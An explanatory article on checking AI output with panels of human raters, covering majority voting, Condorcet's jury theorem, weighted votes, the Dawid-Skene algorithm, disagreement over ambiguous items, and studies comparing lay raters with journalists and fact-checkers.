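# Verifying AI-generated content with panels of human raters: accuracy, capacity and dependence

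## What does it mean to verify AI output with a panel of raters?

Verifying AI output with a panel of raters means having several people each judge the same output, then combining their judgements into one verdict. Juries and examination boards work on the same principle. The need for such panels has become pressing because language models produce text, claims and code much faster than people can check them, and because one person checking alone makes mistakes.

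A panel of raters might, for example, check 1,000 factual claims from a chatbot. Five people look at each claim, search the web if they need to, and mark it true or false. Whichever answer gets at least three votes becomes the verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) split 170 answers from a pool of eleven language models into single claims and found an average of 11.3 claims per answer. At that rate, 1,000 claims would fill fewer than ninety answers.

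Each claim here is an *item*, a piece of output to be judged, and each person is a *rater*. The five raters whose judgements on an item are combined form its *panel*. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns a panel's judgements into one verdict, in this case three votes out of five. Scoring the verdicts requires a *reference answer* for each claim, usually from experts or from a source that settles the matter. *Rater accuracy*, written p, is the probability that a rater judges an item correctly, and the most direct way to estimate it is to compare ratings with reference answers.

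*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with a set-up close to this one. In it, 475 online participants checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The reference answers came from other, high-quality human raters. Single ratings matched the reference answer 75.1% of the time, while the majority vote matched it 80.6% of the time, or about a hundred more sentences judged correctly.

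A panel's verdict depends partly on the rule for combining its ratings. Jain and colleagues let raters choose among five answers, then grouped these into two categories, counting "unsupported", "disputed" and "doesn't require attribution" as inaccurate. They also counted ties as inaccurate. Niwa and colleagues had three professional annotators mark each claim as supported, refuted, or lacking enough information, and a verdict backed by evidence outranked "not enough information". If one annotator found a document refuting a claim and the other two found nothing, the claim was therefore marked as refuted, whereas a simple majority would have left it open. This rule seems right when raters must attach their evidence, but it also lets one annotator who reads a document carelessly overrule two careful colleagues.

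Real output also includes claims that can't be marked true or false. Of the 1,913 claims in that Japanese dataset, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% were refuted, 29.2% lacked enough evidence to decide, and 9.1% were opinions or other statements that nobody could check. About one in five of the claims judged either supported or refuted was wrong. A rater who marked all of those as true without reading them would be right 79% of the time but catch no errors, so a single figure for p can overstate how well a rater detects errors.

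Raters have *independence* when, given the true answer, one rater's mistake on an item makes another rater's mistake on it no more or less likely. Two raters who trust the same outdated web page are not independent. *Verification capacity* is the number of items that the available raters can reach a verdict on in a given time. At the 25.2 ratings per hour that Jain and colleagues recorded in their first experiment, collecting five ratings on each of 1,000 claims would take about 200 hours of work. Niwa and colleagues, whose annotators had to document their evidence, paid about 7.50 US dollars per claim, so 1,000 claims would cost about 7,500 dollars at that rate.

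### Correctness, helpfulness and preference

The raters described so far judge whether a claim is correct. Developers often want to know instead whether an output is helpful, or which of two outputs people prefer. Ratings of helpfulness or preference can differ completely from ratings of correctness.

One question in the Japanese dataset is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model answered, falsely, that there is normally a fee. Niwa and colleagues give the true statement that fire engines in Japan are red as an example of an irrelevant claim. A panel judging correctness should accept the claim about fire engines and reject the one about the fee, while a panel judging helpfulness should reject both. But raters judging helpfulness may well accept the claim about the fee, because it addresses the question directly and a rater who doesn't know the answer has no reason to object.

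*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of rating task. A rater either grades a single output for some property or states a preference between two outputs, typically by choosing "win", "tie" or "lose". These preference options don't let the rater report that both outputs are false, so a model can win every comparison with wrong answers if they are better written than the wrong answers they are compared with.

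What would show a panel to be wrong also depends on whether it is judging correctness, helpfulness or preference. Judgments of correctness can be checked against facts that hold whatever the panel thinks, and judgments of helpfulness against how well the output serves the people who need it. Raters may be poor stand-ins for those people. On human preferences, Jain and colleagues remark, humans are more accurate than AI by definition. This holds for a rater reporting her own preference, but five raters are still a small sample of everyone who will read the output. In simulated rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that decisions to allow or suppress an output based on one rating per item differed from the decision of the whole rater population on 30% of items. Evaluators must also choose which population to ask. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) cites studies in which people from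 different cultural or demographic backgrounds rate "toxicity" or "hate speech" differently, so a single combined label hides some groups' views.

Even "correct" needs a stated standard. OpenAI had 15 trained raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on four qualities, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed the scores in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. In that task, "factual accuracy" meant that the article contained what the summary asserted, so a summary that repeated a reporter's mistake would have earned full marks for accuracy.

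### What agreement is worth

When no reference answer is available, agreement among raters can serve as evidence that they are right, but it is weaker evidence if they share mistakes. Suppose two raters each have p = 0.75 on the 1,000 claims, whether a claim is true or false. If they are independent, both are right on 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56% of the claims, and both are wrong on 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. They agree on 625 claims, and on those they are right 90% of the time. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on all 1,000 claims but are right on only 75% of them. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell whether agreement comes from skill or from shared error.

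Niwa and colleagues provide a mild example. To validate their labels, they asked two more annotators to judge 50 of the claims again, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. But for each claim, the new annotators received the same passage that the first verdict was based on. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the passage had been read correctly, but much weaker evidence that the first search had found the right passage.

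Expert raters also miss errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were deliberately false, so the figure mostly reflects how well the specialists caught errors, and they might do better on ordinary claims. The result still casts doubt on using a specialist's first verdict as the reference answer. When the specialists instead reviewed disputes, comparing the existing verdict with a challenge and evidence from an AI system, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9% over four rounds. Huang and colleagues add that agreement between annotators cannot reveal blind spots they share.

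Another weakness of agreement on helpfulness or quality is that people use rating scales out of habit. Some raters are harsh, some are lenient, and some keep to the middle of the scale whatever they read. In the summary data, two raters gave the same score for factual accuracy in 68.5% of cases, but most raters gave 7s freely, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Weighted kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. It was 0.50 for factual accuracy and only 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not tell from the scores whether the summaries deserved their 7s or the raters could not tell the summaries apart.

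A unanimous preference vote establishes that the raters on the panel like output A better than output B, but not whether A is true.

### Items with more than one reasonable rating

So far we have assumed that each item has one right rating, even if the panel misses it. But some items have several, because the rating criteria can be validly read in more than one way, and a careful rater may find more than one rating reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this *rating indeterminacy*.

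Better instructions can sometimes remove disagreement between raters. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June, so two raters who assume different dates will disree without either making a mistake. Niwa and colleagues address this by attaching a reference time to every claim. Other disagreements are harder to remove. *FECT* (2025) reports that people checking AI-generated claims about customer-service conversations could agree on claims about a customer's feeling when some message implied it. When no message implied any frustration, they had to rely on subjective assumptions to judge a claim that the customer was frustrated, and they did not agree.

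Suppose ten raters must label that last claim "true" or "false". Three think only "true" is reasonable, three think only "false" is, and four would accept either. If three of those four pick "true", the vote is 6 to 4 for "true", and if three pick "false", it is 6 to 4 for "false". The raters' opinions of the customer are the same in both cases, and seven of the ten accept each answer. But the winning answer becomes the reference answer, and any person or AI rater who later gives the other one is marked wrong.

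Forcing raters to pick one answer discards information that can't be recovered from the votes. A 6 to 4 result could come from ten raters with firm and opposite views, or from a hard question with a definite answer that four people got wrong. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no errors, the full set of ratings people found reasonable can be recovered from their forced choices only if the task has a separate option for every such set. When the answers are "yes" and "no", it is enough to add "maybe" and tell raters to pick it whenever both seem reasonable. Alternatively, raters can tick every answer they consider reasonable.

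How much this matters in practice depends on what the labels are for. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), tested nine commercial language models as AI raters on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, the AI rater that best matched people's forced choices performed 31% worse than the one chosen with the tick-all-that-apply method. The cause is general. People and language models break ties differently, and a forced choice records the tie-breaking as if it were judgement.

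Fact-checking datasets also contain such items. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes an automatic search of existing fact-verification benchmarks for suspicious labels, followed by a manual check, which found 117 mislabelled items and 159 ambiguous ones. The checkers agreed on only 52.4% of the flagged examples, but the rate for whole benchmarks must be much higher, since the search had picked these examples out as doubtful. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement fell to 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for claims on which at least one annotator reported being uncertain. Asking raters whether they are sure takes little effort and helps to find items for which p has no clear meaning because there is no single correct judgement.

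### Where panels are used

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish list four uses of human ratings in AI development: fine-tuning a model, supplying the preferences it learns from through reinforcement, labeling data to train AI raters, and scoring the finished model. They contrast the large pools of trained career raters who mark school exams with the smaller, often temporary pools that AI companies hire, in which a few eccentric raters can shift the results. For example, in the summary data, a model called T5 had the highest average score, but two models trained on human feedback overtook it after a statistical correction for harsh raters and for raters who favored the middle of the scale.

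Panels supply the reference answers in benchmarks, the test sets developers use to compare models. These panels are usually small, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* finds that the common practice of using one, three or five raters per item is often insufficient. Volunteer contributors also act as a panel on the social network X, where their ratings determine which Community Notes appear publicly under posts.

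These uses raise the same three questions, about accuracy, dependence and capacity. The accuracy question is how many of a single rater's mistakes a vote of five removes. For independent raters, the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes, gives the number. Dependence matters because mistakes that most of the five share will survive the vote, and adding raters who share them too will not help. Capacity matters because rating the 1,000 claims takes about 200 hours and covers fewer than ninety chatbot answers, so somebody has to decide which items get five raters, which get one, and which get none.

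## When is a majority more accurate than one rater?

A majority vote is more accurate than a single rater when each rater is right more often than wrong and the raters make their mistakes independently. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. It also gives the size of the gain, which depends heavily on how accurate the individual raters are.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

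Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions behind the theorem:

- Raters judge independently of one another.
- All raters have the same accuracy, p.
- The simple majority decides.
- There are exactly two possible answers, and one of them is correct.
- Before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely.

If p is above 0.5, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of raters added and approaches 1. If p is below 0.5, the majority's accuracy falls towards 0. If p is exactly 0.5, accuracy stays at 0.5 however many raters vote.

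An odd number of raters, n, reaches the right verdict whenever at least (n + 1)/2 of them are right. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k raters out of n. Adding up these probabilities gives the accuracy of the majority:

Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If three independent raters are each right with probability p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. This probability rises to 0.837 with five raters and 0.901 with nine. On 1,000 claims, one rater would make about 300 mistakes, a panel of five about 163, and a panel of nine about 99.

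| Rater accuracy | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.980 |

As the rows for 0.4 and 0.6 show, a panel whose raters are each right 40% of the time is wrong exactly as often as a same-sized panel at 60% is right. The majority of nine raters at 40% is right only 26.7% of the time, so it is better to ask just one of them.

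The table also shows how much a panel's accuracy depends on p. The majority of nine raters with p = 0.6 is less accurate than a single rater with p = 0.75. A panel with p = 0.6 would need about 40 members to match nine raters with p = 0.7.

The intuition behind the theorem is that independent raters with the same accuracy, p, behave like repeated tosses of one coin that favours the truth (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a long series settles near p. If p is above one half, that share is too, and the majority is right.

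This explains why very large panels do well, but not why five raters should beat three. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020) give a short proof of that in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. Two extra raters can overturn a verdict only if it was decided by one vote and both vote against it. With three raters at p = 0.7, the panel is wrong by one vote with probability 0.189. Both extra raters are right with probability 0.49, so they correct the verdict in 0.189 × 0.49 = 9.3% of cases. The panel is right by one vote with probability 0.441, and both extra raters are wrong with probability 0.09, so they spoil the verdict in 4.0% of cases. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, which is the rise in accuracy from 0.784 with three raters to 0.837 with five. If the extra raters are right more often than wrong, they always correct more verdicts than they spoil.

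The gains in accuracy shrink as the panel grows, because a single vote decides the verdict less often. If each rater is correct with probability p = 0.7, going from one rater to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven to nine adds 2.7.

All of this compares a panel with one of its members, who does a fraction of the panel's work. A fairer comparison might be with one rater who gets all the panel's time, which Arrhenius and Markström (2024) study in *More, better or different?*. In their simplest model, a voter's accuracy starts at 0.5 and rises in proportion to the time spent. Suppose it rises by one percentage point a minute. One rater with 30 minutes then reaches 0.80, while three raters with ten minutes each reach 0.60 individually and only 0.648 by majority. Arrhenius and Markström call such steady learning unrealistically efficient in most situations. It probably is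 for fact-checking, where raters tend to find most of what there is to find in the first few minutes of searching. If ten minutes were enough for each of the three raters to reach 0.75, their majority would reach 0.844, above the single rater's 0.80. The majority matches the single rater when each of the three reaches just over 0.71.

### Averaging scores

Raters often give scores instead of choosing between two answers, and a parallel result holds for the average of their scores. Suppose a rater's score for a summary consists of its true quality, plus a bias b that the whole pool of raters shares, plus personal noise that averages zero and has variance σ². Averaging n independent raters leaves b as it was, because everyone has the same bias. The noise partly cancels, and its variance falls to σ²/n. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

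b² + σ²/n

Suppose raters using a scale from 1 to 7 score half a point too high on average, and their noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. One rater then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1.44 = 1.69, which corresponds to a typical miss of 1.3 points. Averaging the scores of five raters reduces the squared error to 0.54, a typical miss of about 0.73 points, and averaging nine reduces it to 0.41, or 0.64 points. Adding more raters does not remove the half-point bias.

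If raters are drawn at random from the pool, one rater's habitual harshness counts as noise in this formula, because lenient raters offset it. A larger panel reduces this noise but not the bias of the pool as a whole. If most people in the pool give 7s too readily, a larger panel will also give 7s too readily.

The formula also assumes that raters are independent. Galesic's (2017) version adds a covariance term for noise that raters share and a term for irreducible error.

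Averaging ratings leaves a shared bias unchanged, but voting pushes the panel further in whichever direction its members already lean. This improves accuracy when they lean towards the truth and reduces it on the items where they lean away from it.

### Why accuracy must exceed one half item by item

Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were 75.1% accurate. For five independent raters with that accuracy, the theorem predicts a majority accuracy of about 90%, but the actual majority reached only 80.6%. The study's handling of ties or differences between raters may explain some of the shortfall, but a gap that large would also be expected if some sentences fooled most of their readers.

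In another example, 800 of 1,000 claims are ordinary and 200 are misleading. A misleading claim might repeat a popular myth, or the first search result might be wrong about it. Each rater judges an ordinary claim correctly with probability p = 0.8 and a misleading one with p = 0.3. Within each kind of claim, raters make mistakes independently. Their mean accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, the same as in the first example.

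Nine raters are right on 98.0% of the ordinary claims but on only 9.9% of the misleading ones. Their overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.099 = 0.804, well below the 0.901 they would reach if each rater had a 0.7 chance of being right on every claim. An unlimited panel would get every ordinary claim right and every misleading claim wrong, for an accuracy of 0.80, slightly lower than that of nine raters.

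Accuracy in this example peaks at 0.807 with thirteen raters and then declines. Adding more raters barely improves accuracy on the ordinary claims, which is already near its maximum, but still lowers it on the misleading ones, where opinion is more evenly split. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos also found, using simulations and mathematical analysis, that accuracy averaged over easy and hard tasks is often highest for groups of moderate size. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of this research puts the best size at around five to seven.

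I would not read too much into the exact optimum, because accuracy in the example stays between 0.804 and 0.807 from nine to seventeen raters, a difference too small to notice in practice. Whether accuracy declines at all as the panel grows depends on how hard the misleading claims are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, accuracy never falls with panel size if p is any given distance above one half at least as often as it is the same distance below. The example breaks this condition because p is 0.3 on a fifth of the claims and never 0.7. If p on the misleading claims were 0.2 instead, the condition would hold, and accuracy would rise steadily towards the same limit of 0.80. This limit matters far more than the peak, since it is set by the share of claims on which most raters are right.

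Misleading claims also make a unanimous vote less reliable. If p were 0.7 on every claim, nine raters who all agreed would be wrong about 0.05% of the time. In the mixed set, they would be wrong 7% of the time.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that shared evidence breaks the theorem's assumption of independence, even if the jurors have never spoken to each other. Their example is an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, and consulting more jurors doesn't produce more evidence. If ten jurors have already voted to acquit a guilty defendant, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit as well.

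In Dietrich and List's model, voting corrects jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence but not faults in the evidence itself. Suppose the web pages that raters consult point to the truth for 90% of claims, and each rater reads them correctly with probability 0.8. One rater is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and a majority of nine is right 88% of the time, but no panel can exceed 90%. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading, so even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury may leave reasonable doubt.

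Condorcet's jury theorem requires raters to make independent mistakes and to have a mean accuracy above one half, and realistic sets of items rarely meet both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes how the two conditions conflict. When items are not sorted, mean accuracy may be comfortably above one half, but mistakes cluster on particular items, so raters are not independent. Sorting items into enough kinds makes independence plausible within each kind, but most people will be wrong on some of those kinds.

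An average p of 0.7 is not enough to justify adding raters, because p may still be below one half for some kinds of item, and more votes make the verdict on those items less accurate. Comparing raters' answers with reference answers for a sample of each kind of item, such as health claims or claims about recent events, would show where this happens.

### Raters of unequal accuracy

Real raters also differ in accuracy, and a majority can then be less accurate than its best member. If three independent raters have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, their majority is right 67.3% of the time, so asking only the third would be better. If the weakest rater improves from 0.55 to 0.65, the majority is right 71.9% of the time, more than the best rater's 70%. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, use these two panels to introduce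 a general rule for weighting votes.

The rule follows from the odds. If both answers are equally likely at the start, a vote from a rater with accuracy p makes her answer p/(1 − p) times as likely as the other one. For a rater at 0.9 that is 9 to 1, and for a rater at 0.6 it is 1.5 to 1. When raters are independent, their odds multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote should have the weight

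w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the answer with the larger total wins. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that it is the same rule that machine learning calls naive Bayes.

With natural logarithms, a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and a rater with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. One rater at 0.9 therefore slightly outweighs five at 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.03. If all five disagree with her, the odds are 9 to 7.6 in her favour, which gives her a 54% chance of being right. If a sixth rater at 0.6 also disagreed, she would more likely be wrong than right.

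A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 gets no weight, and a rater below 0.5 gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the answer she rejected. Each rater's weight depends only on her own accuracy.

Adding weaker raters to strong ones can still improve accuracy if the stronger raters' votes count for more. Shapley and Grofman give the example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One strong member alone is right 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority of all five and 92.7% for a weighted vote. The weighted vote gives the two strong members' answer when they agree and the majority answer of the other three when they don't.

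The same arithmetic shows that a narrow majority can be more likely wrong than right when the two answers are not equally likely to begin with. Among the Japanese claims that Niwa and colleagues could settle, about four in five were true. Suppose five raters with p = 0.7 vote 3 to 2 that such a claim is false. Two votes on each side cancel, and the remaining vote shifts the odds towards "false" by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. The odds started at 4 to 1 for "true", so they are still 1.7 to 1 for "true" after the vote, and the panel's verdict is probably wrong.

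Shapley and Grofman propose requiring a special majority for the less likely option, which in this example is that a claim is false. If five raters checked 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, a simple majority would catch 167 of the false claims and wrongly reject 130 true ones. Requiring four votes out of five to reject a claim would raise overall accuracy from 83.7% to 88.1%. The panel would wrongly reject only 25 true claims, but it would catch only 106 false ones. Someone who wants to keep errors out of a medical leaflet should probably use the simple majority despite its lower overall accuracy.

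Weights are only as accurate as the estimates of p used to calculate them. A rater who has judged three test claims and got all three right has an estimated accuracy of 1, which gives her an infinite weight and lets her decide every item alone. Berend and Kontorovich study several remedies. With short records, they use the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight. This prevents infinite weights but loses much of the benefit of having one outstanding rater. They also analyse a Bayesian rule, which combines each record with a prior belief about the rater. If all accuracies seem equally likely beforehand, three right out of three is treated as an accuracy of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1.

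Estimates of a rater's accuracy improve slowly as the rater's record grows. After 20 test claims, an estimate of 0.8 still has a standard error of about 0.09, and accuracies one standard error below and above it give weights of 0.9 and 2.1. When raters are fairly similar and their records are short, a plain majority is likely to do about as well as a weighted vote.

### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

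Raters' agreement with each other can partly replace the reference answers needed for test claims. Grofman and colleagues describe a result by Scott Feld that, on a true-false exam with no answer key, how often a candidate agrees with the majority is a rough guide to her true score.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the true entry. Their algorithm estimates the true answers from the raters' responses and estimated error rates, uses those answers to update each rater's error rates, and repeats.

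Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have each judged the same 100 claims as true or false, and there are no reference answers. Their votes fall into four patterns:

| Pattern of votes | Claims |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ana disagrees with Ben and Cleo | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with Ana and Cleo | 21 |
| Cleo disagrees with Ana and Ben | 21 |

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that each rater has a single accuracy and that true and false claims are equally common. The algorithm then works as follows.

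1. **Start from the majority vote.** Treat the majority's answer to each claim as correct for now.
2. **Score the raters.** Ana is in the majority on 89 claims, and Ben and Cleo are each in the majority on 79. Their provisional accuracies are 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79.
3. **Work out how likely each answer is.** Ana's vote is worth odds of 0.89/0.11 = 8.1, and Ben's and Cleo's votes are worth 0.79/0.21 = 3.8 each. Where all three agree, their answer is 99% likely to be right. Where Ben and Cleo disagree with each other, their votes cancel, and Ana's answer is 89% likely to be right. On the 11 claims where Ana stands alone, she has 8.1 against 3.8 × 3.8 = 14.2, so her answer has a 36% chance.
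4. **Score the raters again, using these probabilities.** Ana now earns 0.36 of a correct answer for each claim on which she stood alone, where the majority vote had given her nothing. She also earns slightly less than a full point for the claims on which she had company. Her total is 88.0. Ben and Cleo drop to 74.6 each, mainly because they no longer get full credit for outvoting her.
5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.**

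| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.890 | 0.790 | 36% |
| After 1 round | 0.880 | 0.746 | 46% |
| After 2 rounds | 0.883 | 0.732 | 50% |
| After 3 rounds | 0.888 | 0.727 | 53% |
| Final | 0.950 | 0.700 | 78% |

From the second round on, Ana's answer is very slightly ahead on the 11 claims where the other two outvoted her. The estimates then take many more rounds to approach their final values, and Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". If the final estimates are right, the new verdicts are correct on 95 of the 100 claims, compared with 89 for the majority vote.

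Raters' accuracies can be calculated from their votes alone, using how often each pair agrees. Of the 100 claims, Ana agrees with Ben on 68 and with Cleo on 68, but Ben and Cleo agree on only 58. Two independent raters with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1). This product is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36 for Ana and Ben, 0.36 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.16 for Ben and Cleo. The only accuracies above one half that fit all three products are 0.95 for Ana and 0.70 for each of the others, as in the last row of the table.

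Keeping probabilities between rounds is an important part of the algorithm. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) presents a quicker version that commits to one answer per claim in each round. On Ana's 11 claims, it would round her 36% chance down to zero, reproduce the majority's verdicts, and stop.

The full algorithm replaces each rater's single accuracy with a table of errors. This table holds the probability of each response for each true answer, according to the documentation by Toloka, a data-labelling company. It lets the algorithm allow for leniency. Suppose a rater accepts 95% of true claims but also 40% of false ones. Her "false" is strong evidence, at 0.60/0.05 = 12 to 1 that the claim is false, while her "true" favours a true claim by only 0.95/0.40, or 2.4 to 1. With a single accuracy, the rater who marks every Japanese claim as true without reading it would get a respectable weight. With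 a table of errors, her votes would count for nothing, because she gives the same response to true and false claims.

The model also extends fairly easily to data in which each rater has judged only some of the items, according to the manual for Stan, a statistical programming language.

Working without reference answers requires assumptions that the votes themselves cannot fully test. One is that raters are better than chance on the whole. Ana's table would fit equally well if she were right 5% of the time and the others 30%, with every verdict reversed. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm towards the solution in which most raters are usually right, even if most are in fact usually wrong. The algorithm may also stop at a solution that is only locally best, as *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) points out.

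A rater must also be equally reliable on all items with the same true answer. This condition fails for misleading claims. When most raters believe a myth, the algorithm rates them as more reliable because they agree, and rates a rater who answered correctly as less reliable.

Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, compare the Dawid-Skene algorithm with majority voting. They construct a case in which most of the crowd are spammers, whose answers are worthless. Majority voting fails in this case however many people vote, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate shrinks exponentially. But they find majority voting more robust when the algorithm's assumptions are wrong. The algorithm is therefore most attractive for large anonymous crowds in which some people click at random, and less attractive for a small panel of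 conscientious raters who all use the same search engine.

The algorithm depends most of all on the raters being independent, whether they are people or AI systems. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are each right on 80 of 100 claims, but Ben and Cleo rely on the same website and make the same mistakes. Ben and Cleo agree on all 100 claims, and Ana agrees with them on 68. The algorithm estimates from those votes that Ben and Cleo are never wrong and that Ana is right on 68% of claims. Its verdicts are right on only 80 claims, but it reports all 100 verdicts as certain.

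## How accurate are panels of ordinary people when tested against experts?

The average rating from about eight ordinary people who read a news article agrees with a professional journalist's rating about as well as a second journalist's does. If they also search for evidence, four people are enough. Panels may do worse on news that is only days old. On images from the best AI generators, individual verdicts are close to chance, so a majority vote adds little accuracy.

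### Panels that read only the headline

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared lay raters with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged as candidates for fact-checking. Three professionals researched every article, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw only the headline and opening lines, and a rating took about 36 seconds. Half of them also saw the publisher's web domain. Each person rated 20 articles on seven scales related to accuracy, which the researchers averaged into one score. Each panel was balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

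The main measure was correlation across articles, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average score of eight lay raters who knew the publisher correlated with the average score of the three fact-checkers at 0.58, and the difference from 0.62 could easily be due to chance. With 22 lay raters, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation among the fact-checkers.

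This comparison overstates how well the lay panels did. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that Allen and colleagues scored the lay panels against the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker against only one other. An average of three is less noisy, so it is easier to predict. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, averaging three of them raises anyone's correlation with the target by a factor of about √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.62)), or 1.16. Dividing the panels' correlation of 0.66 by 1.16 gives 0.57, which is below the fact-checkers' 0.62. The original study's supplementary data also show that even fifty lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker when both were scored the same way. This is still a strong result, given that the lay raters had read only a headline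 and a few lines.

In Allen and colleagues' study, a panel of 26 raters who knew the publisher scored the true article higher in 86% of pairs made up of one true article and one that was not. Allen and colleagues also turned the panel's scores into verdicts of "true" or "not true". These matched the fact-checkers' most common answer on 82.6% of the articles where all three fact-checkers agreed, and on 74.2% of the others. Larger panels barely improved on this. Under the jury theorem, just five independent raters with p = 0.7 would reach 83.7%. That accuracy levelled off around there with 26 raters suggests that the same headlines mislead many readers, although some of the mismatches may be the fact-checkers' mistakes.

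### Panels that search for evidence

Resnick and colleagues tested whether lay raters do better when they know more. They used 368 articles, all of them from either Allen and colleagues' Facebook set or a collection of popular news stories that another team had assembled. Raters from Mechanical Turk scored how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7, under one of three conditions:

- **No research.** The rater skimmed the article for about a minute and scored it.
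- **Individual research.** The rater also spent up to five minutes searching for evidence for and against the article, and pasted in the most convincing link.
- **Collective research.** The rater did not search, but reviewed up to four links that people in the second condition had found. These included the most popular links among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

In every condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article. Four journalists also rated the articles, following the instructions for individual research.

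To compare lay raters with journalists, Resnick and colleagues set one journalist aside and measured how well the other journalists' and the lay raters' ratings correlated with hers. They repeated this for each of the four journalists and averaged the results. The correlation was 0.65 for a single journalist's ratings, 0.70 for the average of two journalists and 0.73 for the average of three. They then drew lay panels of increasing size. The size at which the panel's average rating reached 0.65 is the number of lay raters equivalent to one journalist. A size of 7.69 means using eight raters on 69% of the articles and seven on the rest.

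| Lay raters needed to equal | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| One journalist, all articles | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Two journalists, all articles | over 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Three journalists, all articles | over 54 | 15.22 | over 54 |
| One journalist, Facebook articles only | 7.85 | 3.80 | 4.29 |
| Two journalists, Facebook articles only | over 54 | 9.06 | 25.92 |
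| Three journalists, Facebook articles only | over 54 | 25.11 | over 54 |

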